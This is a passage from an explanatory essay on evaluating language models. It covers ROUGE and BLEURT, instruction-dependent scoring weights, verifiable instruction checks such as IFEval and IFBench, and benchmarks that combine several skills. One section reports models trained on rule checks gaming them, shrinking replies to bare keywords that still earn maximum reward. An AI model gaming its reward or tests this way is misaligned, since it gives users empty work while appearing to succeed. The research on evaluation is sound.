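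| Source of the answers | Calling everything false | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, standard prompt | 79.6% | 89.0% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| Largest GPT-3, long-form prompt | 64.3% | 66.6% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Largest UnifiedQA | 46.1% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Human participant | 6% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 89.5% |

ROUGE-1 labelled answers true or false with 89.0% accuracy, but calling every answer false would have been 79.6% accurate. With the long-form prompt, ROUGE-1 beat that rule by only about two points. The human participant's answers were 94% true, and ROUGE-1 mislabelled 28.3% of them. Depending on which answers it mislabelled, it would have put the participant's truthfulness between 66% and 78%. BLEURT was hardly more accurate than ROUGE-1.

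The trained judge did best in every row, but a rule that called every answer true would have beaten it on the human's answers. It also struggled with multi-sentence answers. It marked one reply false because the reply joked that the largest animal in Loch Ness is the monster before correctly naming the Atlantic salmon. Lin and colleagues trained the judge on TruthfulQA's questions and didn't intend it to handle others.

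Longer answers are even harder for automatic metrics to judge. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2023) took pairs of paragraph-length answers for which people had chosen the better one, and counted how often each metric scored that answer higher. One set of 1,923 pairs came from WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web. Another set of 419 came from the volunteers in the ELI5 study and paired a human answer with a model's.

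| How to pick the better answer | Two WebGPT answers | A human answer and a model's |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 53% | 43% |
| BERTScore | 51% | 46% |
| BLEURT | 54% | 42% |
| Pick the longer one | 57% | 61% |

Guessing would score about 50%, and a score near 100% was not possible because two people comparing the WebGPT answers chose the same one only 73% of the time. Even so, all three metrics did worse than picking the longer answer, and on the pairs with a human answer, they did worse than guessing. The result for factual accuracy was even worse. The human answer was more accurate in 95% of 151 such pairs, but BLEURT gave the more accurate answer the higher score in only 33%.

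The metrics looked a little better when Xu and colleagues hired experts in fields such as biology and law to choose between pairs of answers, agreeing with the experts on 57% to 62% of 109 pairs. Choosing the longer answer matched the experts' choice on 68% of a slightly larger set.

### How poor marks can produce a good ranking

The best evidence for ROUGE-L comes from *Super-NaturalInstructions*. Crowdworkers compared several systems' answers with the references on ten items from each of 60 tasks, and each system's human score was the share of its answers that were at least as good as the reference. Across systems, this score had a linear correlation of 0.998 with ROUGE-L. On types of task that normally call for classification, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.970 with accuracy.

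This result doesn't contradict the near-chance figures for single answers, because it concerns averages. Suppose one system really is better than another, and a metric gives the better system's answer the higher score on a share $p$ of questions, with each question independent of the rest. Over $N$ questions, the chance that the better system comes out ahead on most of them is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{(2p-1)\sqrt{N}}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)$$

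where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p$ is 0.53, the metric is barely better than a coin on one question, but over 1,000 questions it picks the better system about 97% of the time.

An automatic judge's errors can cancel out in the overall score, as they did in TruthfulQA. The trained judge's labels differed from human labels on about a tenth of the smallest GPT-3 model's answers. Yet it rated 35.9% of that model's answers as true, close to the human figure of 37.0%, because it wrongly passed nearly as many answers as it wrongly failed.

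Averaging only removes errors that affect both systems equally. If a metric consistently gives higher scores to longer answers, or to answers that echo the question, then $p$, the probability that it scores the better system higher on a given question, can drop below one half for some pairs of systems. Adding questions then makes the wrong ranking more certain. With $p$ at 0.47, the worse system would score higher about 97% of the time over 1,000 questions. ELI5's validation set has 1,507 questions, and ROUGE-L still scored a system's answers above the longest human answers.

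*Super-NaturalInstructions* avoids most of this danger because its systems' scores are far apart and its answers are mostly short. On the English tasks, a program that copied the input scored 14.2, GPT-3 scored 45.0, the researchers' own model scored 62.0 and a model trained on the test tasks scored 74.3. Almost any sensible metric would rank these systems in the same order, and a high correlation across such a wide range doesn't show that ROUGE-L can separate two systems of similar quality. Exact match would be the usual metric for six of the twelve test categories, such as word analogies. When both the answer and the reference are a single word, ROUGE-L is the same as exact match, with a score of 1 if the words match and 0 if they don't.

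The paper itself warns that ROUGE-L can fail on some tasks, such as rewriting and error correction, where copying the input may score well. If the task is to correct "She go to school every day", a model that returns the sentence unchanged scores 0.83, because five of its six words match the correct answer, "She goes to school every day".

ROUGE-L is a reasonable way to choose between GPT-3 and a much stronger system for short tasks, but not to judge whether a particular explanation of the flu vaccine is good. Adding more test questions wouldn't help with that judgment.

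### Word overlap in current research

Researchers still use ROUGE-L to decide whether individual answers are correct. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice in work on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a model. To test a hallucination detector, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many use ROUGE-L to label them. A common rule treats any answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination. If the reference answer is "Paris", the rule labels "The capital of France is Paris" a hallucination because it scores 0.29.

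Three annotators checked 200 answers that a small Mistral model gave to real Google queries. ROUGE-L caught 96% of the answers the annotators considered wrong, but only 40% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, caught the same share of errors, and 74% of the answers it flagged were wrong. The sample deliberately included many cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary answers.

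Length again contributed to the misjudgments. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. The formula makes this almost unavoidable when references are short. With a five-word reference, for example, no answer longer than 28 words can reach 0.3.

Faulty labels then distort the research that relies on them. One detector flags an answer if the model that wrote it gave its words a low probability. When Mistral's answers to the Google queries were labeled with ROUGE-L, the detector scored 0.852 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the judge's labels, it scored 0.584, barely better than guessing. A researcher who used ROUGE-L would have wrongly thought the detector was good.

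Much of ROUGE-L's error seems to come from the fixed cut-off. When used only to rank answers, ROUGE-L agreed fairly well with the judge's labels, scoring 0.88 and 0.83 on the same scale for the two models in the study. BERTScore did worse, at 0.77 and 0.73. Showing the models five sample answers in the expected format also narrowed the gap between ROUGE-L and the judge for most detectors, but this helps only when the evaluator can dictate the format.

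The two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are far weaker than the leading systems of 2026, and the questions called for brief factual answers. But the limit on long answers applies to any model because it follows from the formula. It will affect a model that answers a simple question in three paragraphs more often than one that answers in a phrase.

A metric based on similarity also gives its top score to a copy of the reference, so an answer that improves on the reference loses marks for being different. No change to the formula can fix this weakness, and better models expose it. In a study by Xu and colleagues, experts preferred GPT-3's answers to popular human answers from Reddit 61.8% of the time on average, ranging from 24% in history to 90% in economics and law. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which GPT-3's summaries scored higher than the reference summaries,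 which may help to explain HELM's result.

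## Why does a fixed set of metrics fail on instructions that make several demands?

Suppose a user types this request: "I save \$1,200 at 5% a year, compounded yearly. What will I have after two years, and will it double in ten? Explain to a 12-year-old in under 80 words." The sums are easy. Two years of growth give $1{,}200 \times 1.05^2$, or \$1,323, and ten years give about \$1,955. Doubling takes about 14 years. A good reply could be:

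> After two years you'll have \$1,323. In the first year the bank adds 5% of \$1,200, which is \$60. In the second year it adds 5% of \$1,260, which is \$63, because your interest earns interest too. After ten years you'd have about \$1,955, and doubling your money to \$2,400 takes about 14 years.

The reply has 56 words, both answers are right, and most 12-year-olds could probably follow it. GSM8K's last-number rule would still give it 0, because the stored answer would be 1,323 and the last number in the reply is 14. The reply counts as truthful under TruthfulQA's definition because it asserts nothing false, but so do some much worse replies.

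| Reply | Last number is 1,323 | Asserts nothing false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation above | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "\$1,323" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two pages of correct algebra ending in "\$1,323" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "It doubles within ten years. After two, you'll have \$1,323." | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the explanation does what the user asked, but it ties for last place. Adding the informativeness score that Lin and colleagues used alongside truthfulness would move the explanation above "I don't know", but it would still rank below the bare figure and the algebra. None of these metrics measures whether an answer suits the reader's age or stays within the word limit, so the two pages of algebra lose no points for being far too long and too hard.

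### Metrics that need a particular input

Rewording the explanation to put \$1,323 last would raise the score, but the user has no reason to want that. The request also has two answers, a sum of money and a "no", and a rule that extracts one number can't capture the "no".

A different extraction rule doesn't help. XTuner, a library for training language models, has two rules for GSM8K replies. Its strict rule looks for a number after four hash signs, the marker used in GSM8K's stored solutions, so it would find nothing in the explanation. Its flexible rule is the same last-number rule.

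Few benchmarks make answers easier to extract than GSM8K, but even there the choice of extraction rule matters a lot. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, saved one model's replies to all 1,319 test questions and scored the same text in three ways. Accuracy was 90.37% using the last number, 87.87% using the number after the marker, and 54.59% using a looser search for phrases and equals signs.

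Scoring truthfulness with a simple program requires lists of true and false answers, like those Lin and colleagues wrote for each TruthfulQA question. Nobody has written such lists for the savings request, because it didn't exist until the user typed it. A person could judge the reply without lists, but would have to work out which claims are true, a step the lists let the program skip.

### Leaving out a criterion or applying the wrong one

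An evaluator could add two metrics, one that rewards replies under 80 words and one that rewards simple language. These would improve the evaluation of the savings request. But another user might ask for a detailed comparison of two mortgage contracts for her solicitor. The word limit would penalise any adequate reply, and the language metric would penalise the legal terms that the solicitor needs.

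A fixed set of metrics can make two kinds of error. It can omit a criterion the instruction needs, so bad replies score too high, or apply one the instruction doesn't call for, so good replies score too low. Adding metrics reduces omissions but risks applying more irrelevant criteria, and removing metrics does the reverse. Some criteria, such as consistency, are nearly harmless to apply everywhere, since few users want a reply that contradicts itself, but length and level of detail are not.

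While building FLASK, Ye and colleagues first let a model assign any number of skills to each instruction, and it misapplied readability by assigning it to most instructions. They wanted readability to count for a request such as a LinkedIn profile template, but not for a logic problem.

Their results also show that two reasonable criteria can conflict directly. Across twelve models, average reply length correlated at 0.737 with the completeness score and at −0.725 with the conciseness score. A set of metrics that includes only one of the two will tend to favour long replies (for completeness) or short replies (for conciseness), whatever the user asked for.

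### Why no fixed weights can work

Perhaps the evaluator could keep both criteria and choose the weights carefully. A small example shows why this fails. Take two replies to a question about compound interest, one a single sentence and the other a full page. On a scale of 1 to 5, the short reply scores 5 for brevity and 2 for completeness, and the long reply scores 2 and 5. Let $a$ be the weight on brevity and $b$ the weight on completeness. Then

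$$S_{\text{short}} = 5a + 2b, \qquad S_{\text{long}} = 2a + 5b, \qquad S_{\text{short}} - S_{\text{long}} = 3(a - b)$$

The short reply wins exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. It should win if the user wrote "answer in one sentence", but the long reply should win if the user wrote "explain in depth", which requires $b$ to be greater than $a$. No fixed pair of weights can pick the right reply for both instructions, and equal weights always produce a tie.

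The weighted sum isn't to blame. An evaluator could multiply the scores, take the lower of the two, or feed them into a neural network. Whatever the rule, it receives 5 and 2 for one reply and 2 and 5 for the other, and it receives the same numbers whichever instruction the user typed. It has to give both users the same verdict. In general, if $y$ is a reply and each metric $m_i$ depends only on $y$, then any score of the form

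$$S(y) = F\big(m_1(y), \dots, m_k(y)\big)$$

puts two replies in the same order for every instruction.

*Evolutionary Soups* (2026) proves a similar result for producing replies instead of scoring them. The method blends several models, each with a different objective, into one. If the best blend varies with the input, a blend with fixed proportions can't match it.

Both results depend on the right order, or the right blend, changing from one instruction to another. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, built a dataset in which it always does. GPT-4 Turbo wrote pairs of replies to the same prompt, along with two criteria that favour opposite replies. For a prompt asking for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, one criterion favours the essay with nutritional and historical facts, and the other favours the essay about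 the economics of the food industry.

Graders that didn't see the criterion chose the right reply about 50% of the time, as the design guaranteed. GPT-4 Turbo chose correctly 90% of the time when it could see a one-sentence criterion, and people who checked 100 items agreed with the dataset's labels on 97%. Readers who know what the user wants therefore agree that the better reply has changed, so the reversal isn't an artefact of invented scores.

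The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary use, since Pitis and colleagues designed every pair to reverse. They also tested GPT-4 Turbo on ordinary conversations from Chatbot Arena, where it agreed with the user's vote 72% of the time. Adding a generated description of what the user might have wanted raised agreement to 77%, a much smaller gain. But the grader had already read the user's request, so the gain reflects only what the request left out.

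How often users want each reply matters because fixed weights can be right most of the time. If 90% of users want the long reply and 10% want the short one, weights that favour completeness will rank the pair correctly for the 90%. An evaluator who wants a rough average over typical requests might accept that, even though the ranking is wrong every time for the other 10%.

### Weights that depend on the instruction

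The natural repair is to let the weights change. If $x$ is the instruction, the score becomes

$$S(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x)\, m_i(y), \qquad w_i(x) \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i(x) = 1$$

For "answer in one sentence", a weight of 0.8 on brevity and 0.2 on completeness gives the short reply a score of 4.4 and the long one 2.6. For "explain in depth", swapping the weights swaps the scores. A weight of zero drops a criterion, so choosing a few criteria for each instruction is a special case of this formula. Changing the weights can correct misapplied criteria but not omitted ones, because only criteria on the list can have weights.

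Wang, Xiong and colleagues built a scorer of this kind in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It is a reward model, which scores replies so that developers can use the scores to train another model. It rates each reply on 19 objectives, such as correctness and verbosity, and a small network sets their weights based on the prompt. Wang and colleagues call fixed weights "too rigid". They want safety to count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous reply, and much less when someone needs help with a math problem.

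The scorer that combines 19 separate ratings using changing weights scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer prefers the better of two replies. A conventional single-score model of the same size, also from the Llama 3 family, scored 83.6. The changing weights may explain only part of that gap, because the conventional model also lacked the 19 ratings, and the main comparison doesn't include a version with 19 ratings and fixed weights.

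One part of the design still doesn't adapt to the prompt. Most of the 19 ratings favoured longer replies, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a verbosity penalty from each rating. That penalty is the same size whether the user wants one sentence or ten pages.

### Metrics that read the instruction

The proof assumed that each metric depends only on the reply, but a metric can also depend on the request. For example, "brevity" could become "as short as the user asked" and "completeness" could become "as complete as the user asked". The two replies about compound interest might then score as follows.

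| Instruction | Reply | As short as asked | As complete as asked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in one sentence | Short | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Answer in one sentence | Long | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Explain in depth | Short | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Explain in depth | Long | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The two metrics keep the same names and equal, fixed weights throughout, yet the right reply wins both times. This is possible because each metric's score now depends on the instruction as well as the reply. $m_i(y)$ has become $m_i(x, y)$, so the proof no longer applies.

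An evaluator could go further and use a single metric, whether the reply does what the user asked. This metric fits any instruction, but it leaves the grader to work out what each instruction requires. For the savings request, the grader has to notice that there are two questions, that a 12-year-old may not know what "compounded" means, and that 80 words is a limit and not a target. Someone still has to make such judgements afresh for each instruction, but now makes them when applying the metric instead of when choosing metrics.

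FLASK itself uses a fixed list of twelve skills, and only the selection varies from one instruction to the next. Some of these skills already depend on the instruction. A reply gets full marks for comprehension only if it fulfils all the instruction's requirements, and the skill's definition also covers the instruction's implicit purpose. A grader could apply the comprehension skill to every request without harm, but a low mark wouldn't show which requirement the reply had missed. Ye and colleagues make much the same complaint about preference scores.

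The scoring guide for completeness, by contrast, requires "providing as much detail as possible" and several examples for full marks. A grader who followed it literally would mark down the 56-word explanation and reward the two pages of algebra. FLASK needs to select skills largely because some of its scoring guides don't account for how much detail the user wanted.

Even exact match depends on the instruction, but only through the stored answer, which someone wrote in advance after reading the question. That works well for an answer like \$1,323, but a stored number can't show whether a reply suits a given reading age.

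The FLASK argument is therefore right about metrics that ignore the instruction, but too broad if it means every fixed list of metrics. A fixed list can work if a person or model reads each instruction and adjusts the scoring to fit. This can happen when a person writes a reference answer, a network sets the weights, or a judge grades the reply.

A judge may not use the instruction it is given. Pitis and colleagues told judges that they were looking for bad examples and should rate poor replies higher. GPT-4 Turbo normally agreed with Chatbot Arena voters 72% of the time, so reversing all its verdicts would have cut agreement to 28%, but it fell only to 39%. Agreement for UltraRM, a smaller reward model, fell only from 77% to 72%. The criterion is strange and these are 2024 models, so newer judges may well do better. Still, evaluators who rely on a judge to take the instruction into account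 need to test whether it does.

### Requirements that a program can check

Some requirements take no judgement to interpret. A program can check "under 80 words" with only the number 80 and a way to count. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark built from requirements of this kind. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement, including word limits, required keywords, a set number of bullet points and a ban on commas.

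IFEval is a partial exception to the FLASK argument. Its list of checks is fixed, but each check applies only to prompts that contain the matching requirement, and any number it uses, such as a word limit, comes from the prompt. IFEval therefore never penalises a reply for its word count unless the prompt restricts it. This works because Zhou and colleagues inserted the requirements themselves and know which checks belong to each prompt. For an ordinary user's request, a person or a model would first have to find the requirements in the text.

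Even these checks can give wrong results. If a user asks for an email that ends with a particular sentence and the model puts that sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails the reply because of the formatting symbols. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a second, looser score, which also accepts a reply if it passes after the program strips out bold and italics or drops the first or last line. But this score can accept replies that should fail. Suppose a reply to the savings request has 85 words, seven of them in an opening line that says "Sure, here's an explanation for a 12-year-old:". The looser check drops that line, counts 78 words and passes a reply that is over the limit.

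The requirement that a 12-year-old should understand the reply is much harder to check. Formulas for reading level do exist, and the most popular is the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"The bond's yield fell as its price rose" has eight words of one syllable each, so its Flesch-Kincaid grade is −0.67, below the first year of school. Few 12-year-olds could explain what the sentence means. Shuffling its words into nonsense wouldn't change the grade, because the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables.

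*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability metrics with human judgements and found that most, including Flesch–Kincaid, correlated poorly. Language models did better, partly because they could account for the background knowledge a text requires, but the best reached a correlation of only 0.56. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) reports a similar pattern across five datasets, with correlations of up to 0.73 for model-based metrics.

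People don't agree much either. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Ye and colleagues' human graders reached 0.730 for logical correctness but only 0.089 for readability. Their scoring guide covers clarity in general, and graders might agree more if they were told the reader was 12 years old. But a program can't match a standard that people haven't agreed on, which is why Zhou and colleagues left out requests such as "write with a funny tone".

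Later benchmarks have longer lists of checks. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new requirements. Small models were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of the time, such as Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of the requirements from users, then kept only those that a program could easily check. They acknowledge that not every requirement users set is simple to verify. One requirement on the list is a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, which is easy to count but which not many people need.

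More importantly, the checks don't test whether the model did the task. A reply containing only the word "money" would meet an 80-word limit. This became a practical problem when developers began using the checks as rewards in training. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval, which rates the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

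In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on the same kind of checks. The median reply shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. Some replies contained only the required keywords. This is another case of omission, and training makes it easy to see because the model learns to produce whatever passes the checks.

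Goldstein and colleagues' own benchmark asks for whole documents and adds requirements about content. In a document on the ice hockey world championships, one section has to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and trace the event back to its first official tournament. A program can check the first two requirements, and a model judge checks the third. The best average score was 0.96 on tasks with an outline and 0.84 on tasks without one, so even the leading 2026 models don't meet every requirement.

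The judge's score for agreement with human annotators is only 0.73 out of 1. Training on these tasks prevented the collapse into keywords, but it raised scores on two outside benchmarks by less than one point. LIFT, like IFEval, has fixed types of requirement. But in LIFT a model writes new content requirements for each document, and these stop an empty reply from scoring well.

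## Do scores on separate skills predict performance when skills are combined?

Separate benchmarks could still replace composite tests if a model's success on each part of a request predicted its success on the whole. An evaluator could then run separate tests for arithmetic, length and readability, and calculate how often the model would reply well to requests like the savings one.

### Multiplying success rates

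Suppose a model gets the sums right in 95% of such requests, keeps to the word limit in 90% and writes at a suitable level in 80%. If these successes are independent, so that success on one demand makes success on another neither more nor less likely, the model meets all three in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68.4%, of requests. For two skills with success rates $S_1$ and $S_2$, the rule is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = S_1 \times S_2$$

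In practice, successes on different skills are rarely independent, because a request that is hard in one way is often hard in others. This matters little when the success rates are high. If no request involves more than one kind of failure, the model fails 5% + 10% + 20% = 35% of requests. If the failures overlap as much as possible, it fails 20%. The share of good replies therefore lies between 65% and 80%, however the failures are related. It can drop below 65% only if the success rates themselves drop, for example because the model makes more arithmetic mistakes when it has to keep a reply short.

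Under the rule, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 60% of ten-step tasks, even if it had no trouble combining the steps. A low score on a long task is therefore not enough to show that a model combines steps poorly.

### Two school problems in a row

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues tested the rule in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) with 1,200 problems, each made by chaining two GSM8K questions. In one problem, the first question is how many of 27 unicorns are females living in the Scottish Highlands, if a third of the unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second question, which is how big Timothy's locker is. Peter's locker is a quarter the size of Zack's, and Zack's is half the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches. Neither half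 is harder than an ordinary GSM8K question.

Let $S_1$ be a model's accuracy on the opening questions alone, $S_2$ its accuracy on the later questions with the right number already filled in, and $S_{\text{comp}}$ its accuracy on the chained problems. The gap is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

A model that scores 90% on each half should solve 81% of the chained problems. If it solves 65%, the gap is −16 points.

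Most models fell below the baseline, and small, cheap models generally fell furthest. Hosseini and colleagues compared an expensive and a cheap model from each of four families, and the cheap model's gap was between 2 and 12 times as large. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on GSM8K but did much worse on the chained problems. Specialising in mathematics didn't eliminate the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT solved more than 80% of the competition problems in the MATH benchmark, but fewer than 60% of the chained school problems.

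Most models did about equally well on the original GSM8K questions and on versions with a changed number, so memorised test questions probably don't explain why they struggled with linked questions. Their replies suggested two other causes. Some models got the first question wrong more often when another followed it, typically because they overlooked words such as "each" or "per month". Models also made more mistakes on the second question even after answering the first correctly. They had much less trouble when the two questions in a prompt were unrelated, so the difficulty came mainly from having to use one answer in the next problem.

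Training can raise a model's accuracy on single problems while lowering it on chained ones. Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions. For the first 100 steps, its accuracy rose on both GSM8K and the chained problems. By step 400, its GSM8K accuracy had risen further, but its accuracy on the chained problems had fallen.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of their gaps don't describe current systems. The chained problems also use nearly the same skill twice, while the savings request combines arithmetic with writing.

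### Switching from one skill to another

*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Skill²-Bench, which tests models on tasks that combine skills from different domains. It covers 558 skills in nine domains, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. A language model combined questions from these domains into tasks of 2 to 10 steps, and neighbouring steps always came from different domains.

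Some switches are harder than others, and He and colleagues measure the difficulty with a number they call skill entropy. For a switch from skill $a$ to skill $b$, it is

$$\text{SkE}(a,b) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{Acc}(a)+\text{Acc}(b)\big)+0.1}{\text{Acc}(a,b)+0.1}$$

$\text{Acc}(a)$ and $\text{Acc}(b)$ are a reference model's accuracies on questions that use only skill $a$ or only skill $b$, and $\text{Acc}(a,b)$ is its average accuracy over the two steps of a mixed task. If the model scores 90% and 70% on the separate skills but averages 65% on the mixed task, the skill entropy is 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. A value of 1 means that mixing the skills does not lower accuracy. The order of the skills matters, since moving from planning to coding may be harder than the reverse. The name is only an analogy with entropy in information theory.

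Skill²-Bench gives credit for each step, so the formula uses an average where the earlier baseline used a product. A task's entropy is the average over its switches. Because there are roughly 310,000 ordered pairs of skills, He and colleagues estimated the values from small samples instead of testing every pair, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the reference model. Individual values are therefore rough, but when they repeated the estimates with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, more than 80% of the tasks stayed in the same difficulty band.

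They then tested twelve models on 300 tasks. The table compares accuracy on multi-step questions that use a single skill with accuracy on the same skills inside mixed tasks, averaged over five domains.

| Model | Single skill | Mixed task | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 | 6% |
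| o4-mini | 59.1% | 52.2% | 6.9 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 52.4% | 43.3% | 9.1 | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.1% | 45.6% | 6.5 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 | 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 | 44% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 14.4% | 7.2% | 7.2 | 50% |

All twelve models lost accuracy in the mixed tasks, and the three strongest lost the least. Measuring the loss in points understates the difference between strong and weak models, because a weak model has fewer points to lose. Olmo-3-7B-Think lost 7.2 points, which was half its accuracy.

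The loss also varied by domain. GPT-5.5's planning accuracy fell from 58.2% to 44.5%, while its coding accuracy hardly changed. Most models did worse on tasks with higher skill entropy, though often by only a few points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the easiest third of tasks and 72.2% on the hardest.

The most common failure was to keep using the previous step's skill. After a geometry calculation, for example, one model answered with a short number when the next step called for a long passage on a theme. Separate mathematics and writing benchmarks are unlikely to reveal this kind of mistake, because neither requires the model to change format partway through.

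The scores are averages over steps, so they are a poor measure of how often a model completes a whole task. If every step were independent and equally hard, Claude Opus 4.7's drop from 75.0% to 70.7% would reduce its chance of completing a five-step task from 24% to 18%.

The tasks are also rather artificial. One published example starts with a right-angled triangle, moves to a puzzle about who lives in which house, and ends with ideas for a product that combines a Honda Civic with a Tesla. Few users would make such a request, and the skills that ordinary requests need may fit together more naturally.

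### Problems that models solve in pieces but not whole

A model could fail a long problem because it can't do one of the steps, because it doesn't know which steps to take, or because it can't put the results together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, tried to tell these apart with a method called OracleLadder. GPT-5.4 wrote a roadmap for each of 354 mathematics problems, listing the intermediate results that lead to a solution. The model under test then attempted the whole problem with three levels of help:

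- the problem alone
- the problem and the roadmap
- the problem, the roadmap and the correct answer to each listed step

It also attempted each listed step on its own. The model had eight attempts at every stage, and one correct attempt counted as success.

A problem counted towards a model's "composition gap" if the model solved every tested step alone but never solved the whole problem, even when given the steps' answers. The gap covered 33–48% of the problems for the six models tested. Removing cases that GPT-5.5 flagged as likely grading errors, such as a faulty reference answer, reduced this to 24–37%. The table gives the figures for four of the models.

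| Model | Solved without help | Composition gap | Gap without likely grading errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.5% | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 40.4% | 35.3% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 48.3% | 37.0% |

These shares don't describe mathematics in general, because Wang and colleagues selected the problems to show this kind of failure. They kept a problem only if Qwen3-8B-Base failed all eight attempts at it but solved each tested step at least once. When they instead selected problems only because the model failed the whole problem, the composition gap accounted for none of the 35 MATH500 problems and one of the 38 AIME problems. In that test, the model was a later version of Qwen3-8B, and it nearly always failed at least one step. Those roadmaps also had about twice as many steps, which made it harder to pass them all.

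Even on the selected problems, "solved every step" is a weak standard, because a model that solves a step one time in eight passes the test for that step. Supplying the answers removes this problem, since the model no longer needs to solve the steps itself. But the step test excluded the roadmap's final step, which combines the earlier results, because its answer is usually the answer to the whole problem. A model that lacks the mathematics for that final step would therefore show a composition gap even if it could combine results well.

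Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base had failed at every level of help. They judged that 50 had incomplete roadmaps, 26 had grading faults and only 18 showed a real failure to combine the steps. When the same model tried those 18 again, it solved 11 at least once. Another 8-billion-parameter model, given the answers to the steps, solved 16 at least once.

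One case is hard to explain away. That model solved both steps of a geometry problem in all eight attempts, but failed the whole problem all eight times when given both answers. It gave an area of 5 or 65/4, but the correct area is 19/4. Given the same information, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. So a model can fail to combine steps it can solve separately, but this is probably much rarer than the 24–37% suggests.

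OracleLadder gives better evidence about planning. On 7–12% of the 354 problems, the models could solve each step alone but solved the whole problem only when given the roadmap. On the 38 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B solved 17 with the correct roadmap, but only 5 with general advice on breaking down a problem or with a roadmap for a different problem. Choosing the steps is itself a skill, and separate tests of the steps can't measure it because the test writer has already chosen them.

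### Many requirements in one reply

Users often want one piece of text to meet several requirements at once. *When Instructions Multiply* introduced two benchmarks that test this. ManyIFEval takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and adds one to ten of that benchmark's requirements to each. StyleMBPP takes 500 short Python problems and adds one to six style rules to each, such as a maximum line length. The requirements never conflict, and a program can check all of them. Each task stays the same as the number of requirements grows, so a falling score can't come from a switch to harder tasks.

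For all ten models tested, the share of replies that met every requirement fell as the number of requirements grew. On StyleMBPP, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, while the share that also followed every style rule fell.

Some of that fall would occur even if the model followed each requirement equally reliably, because the success rates multiply. In one set of ManyIFEval results, 57.4% of replies with five requirements met all of them, which is what an independent success rate of 89.5% on each requirement would produce. At that rate, 33% of replies would be fully successful with ten requirements, the maximum. The measured share with more than five requirements was 21.3%, so the model seems to have followed individual requirements less reliably when there were more of them. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, put the same two shares at 81.5% and 65.7%, which would have hidden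 much of the fall.

The decline was nevertheless regular enough to predict. If $n$ is the number of requirements, a logistic regression estimates the chance of meeting all of them as

$$P(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bn)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to a sample of results. This predicted success with an error of about 10%, even for combinations of requirements that weren't in the sample. About 500 samples were enough for ManyIFEval and 300 for StyleMBPP. With data on up to nine requirements, the average error in predicting success with ten was only 0.03.

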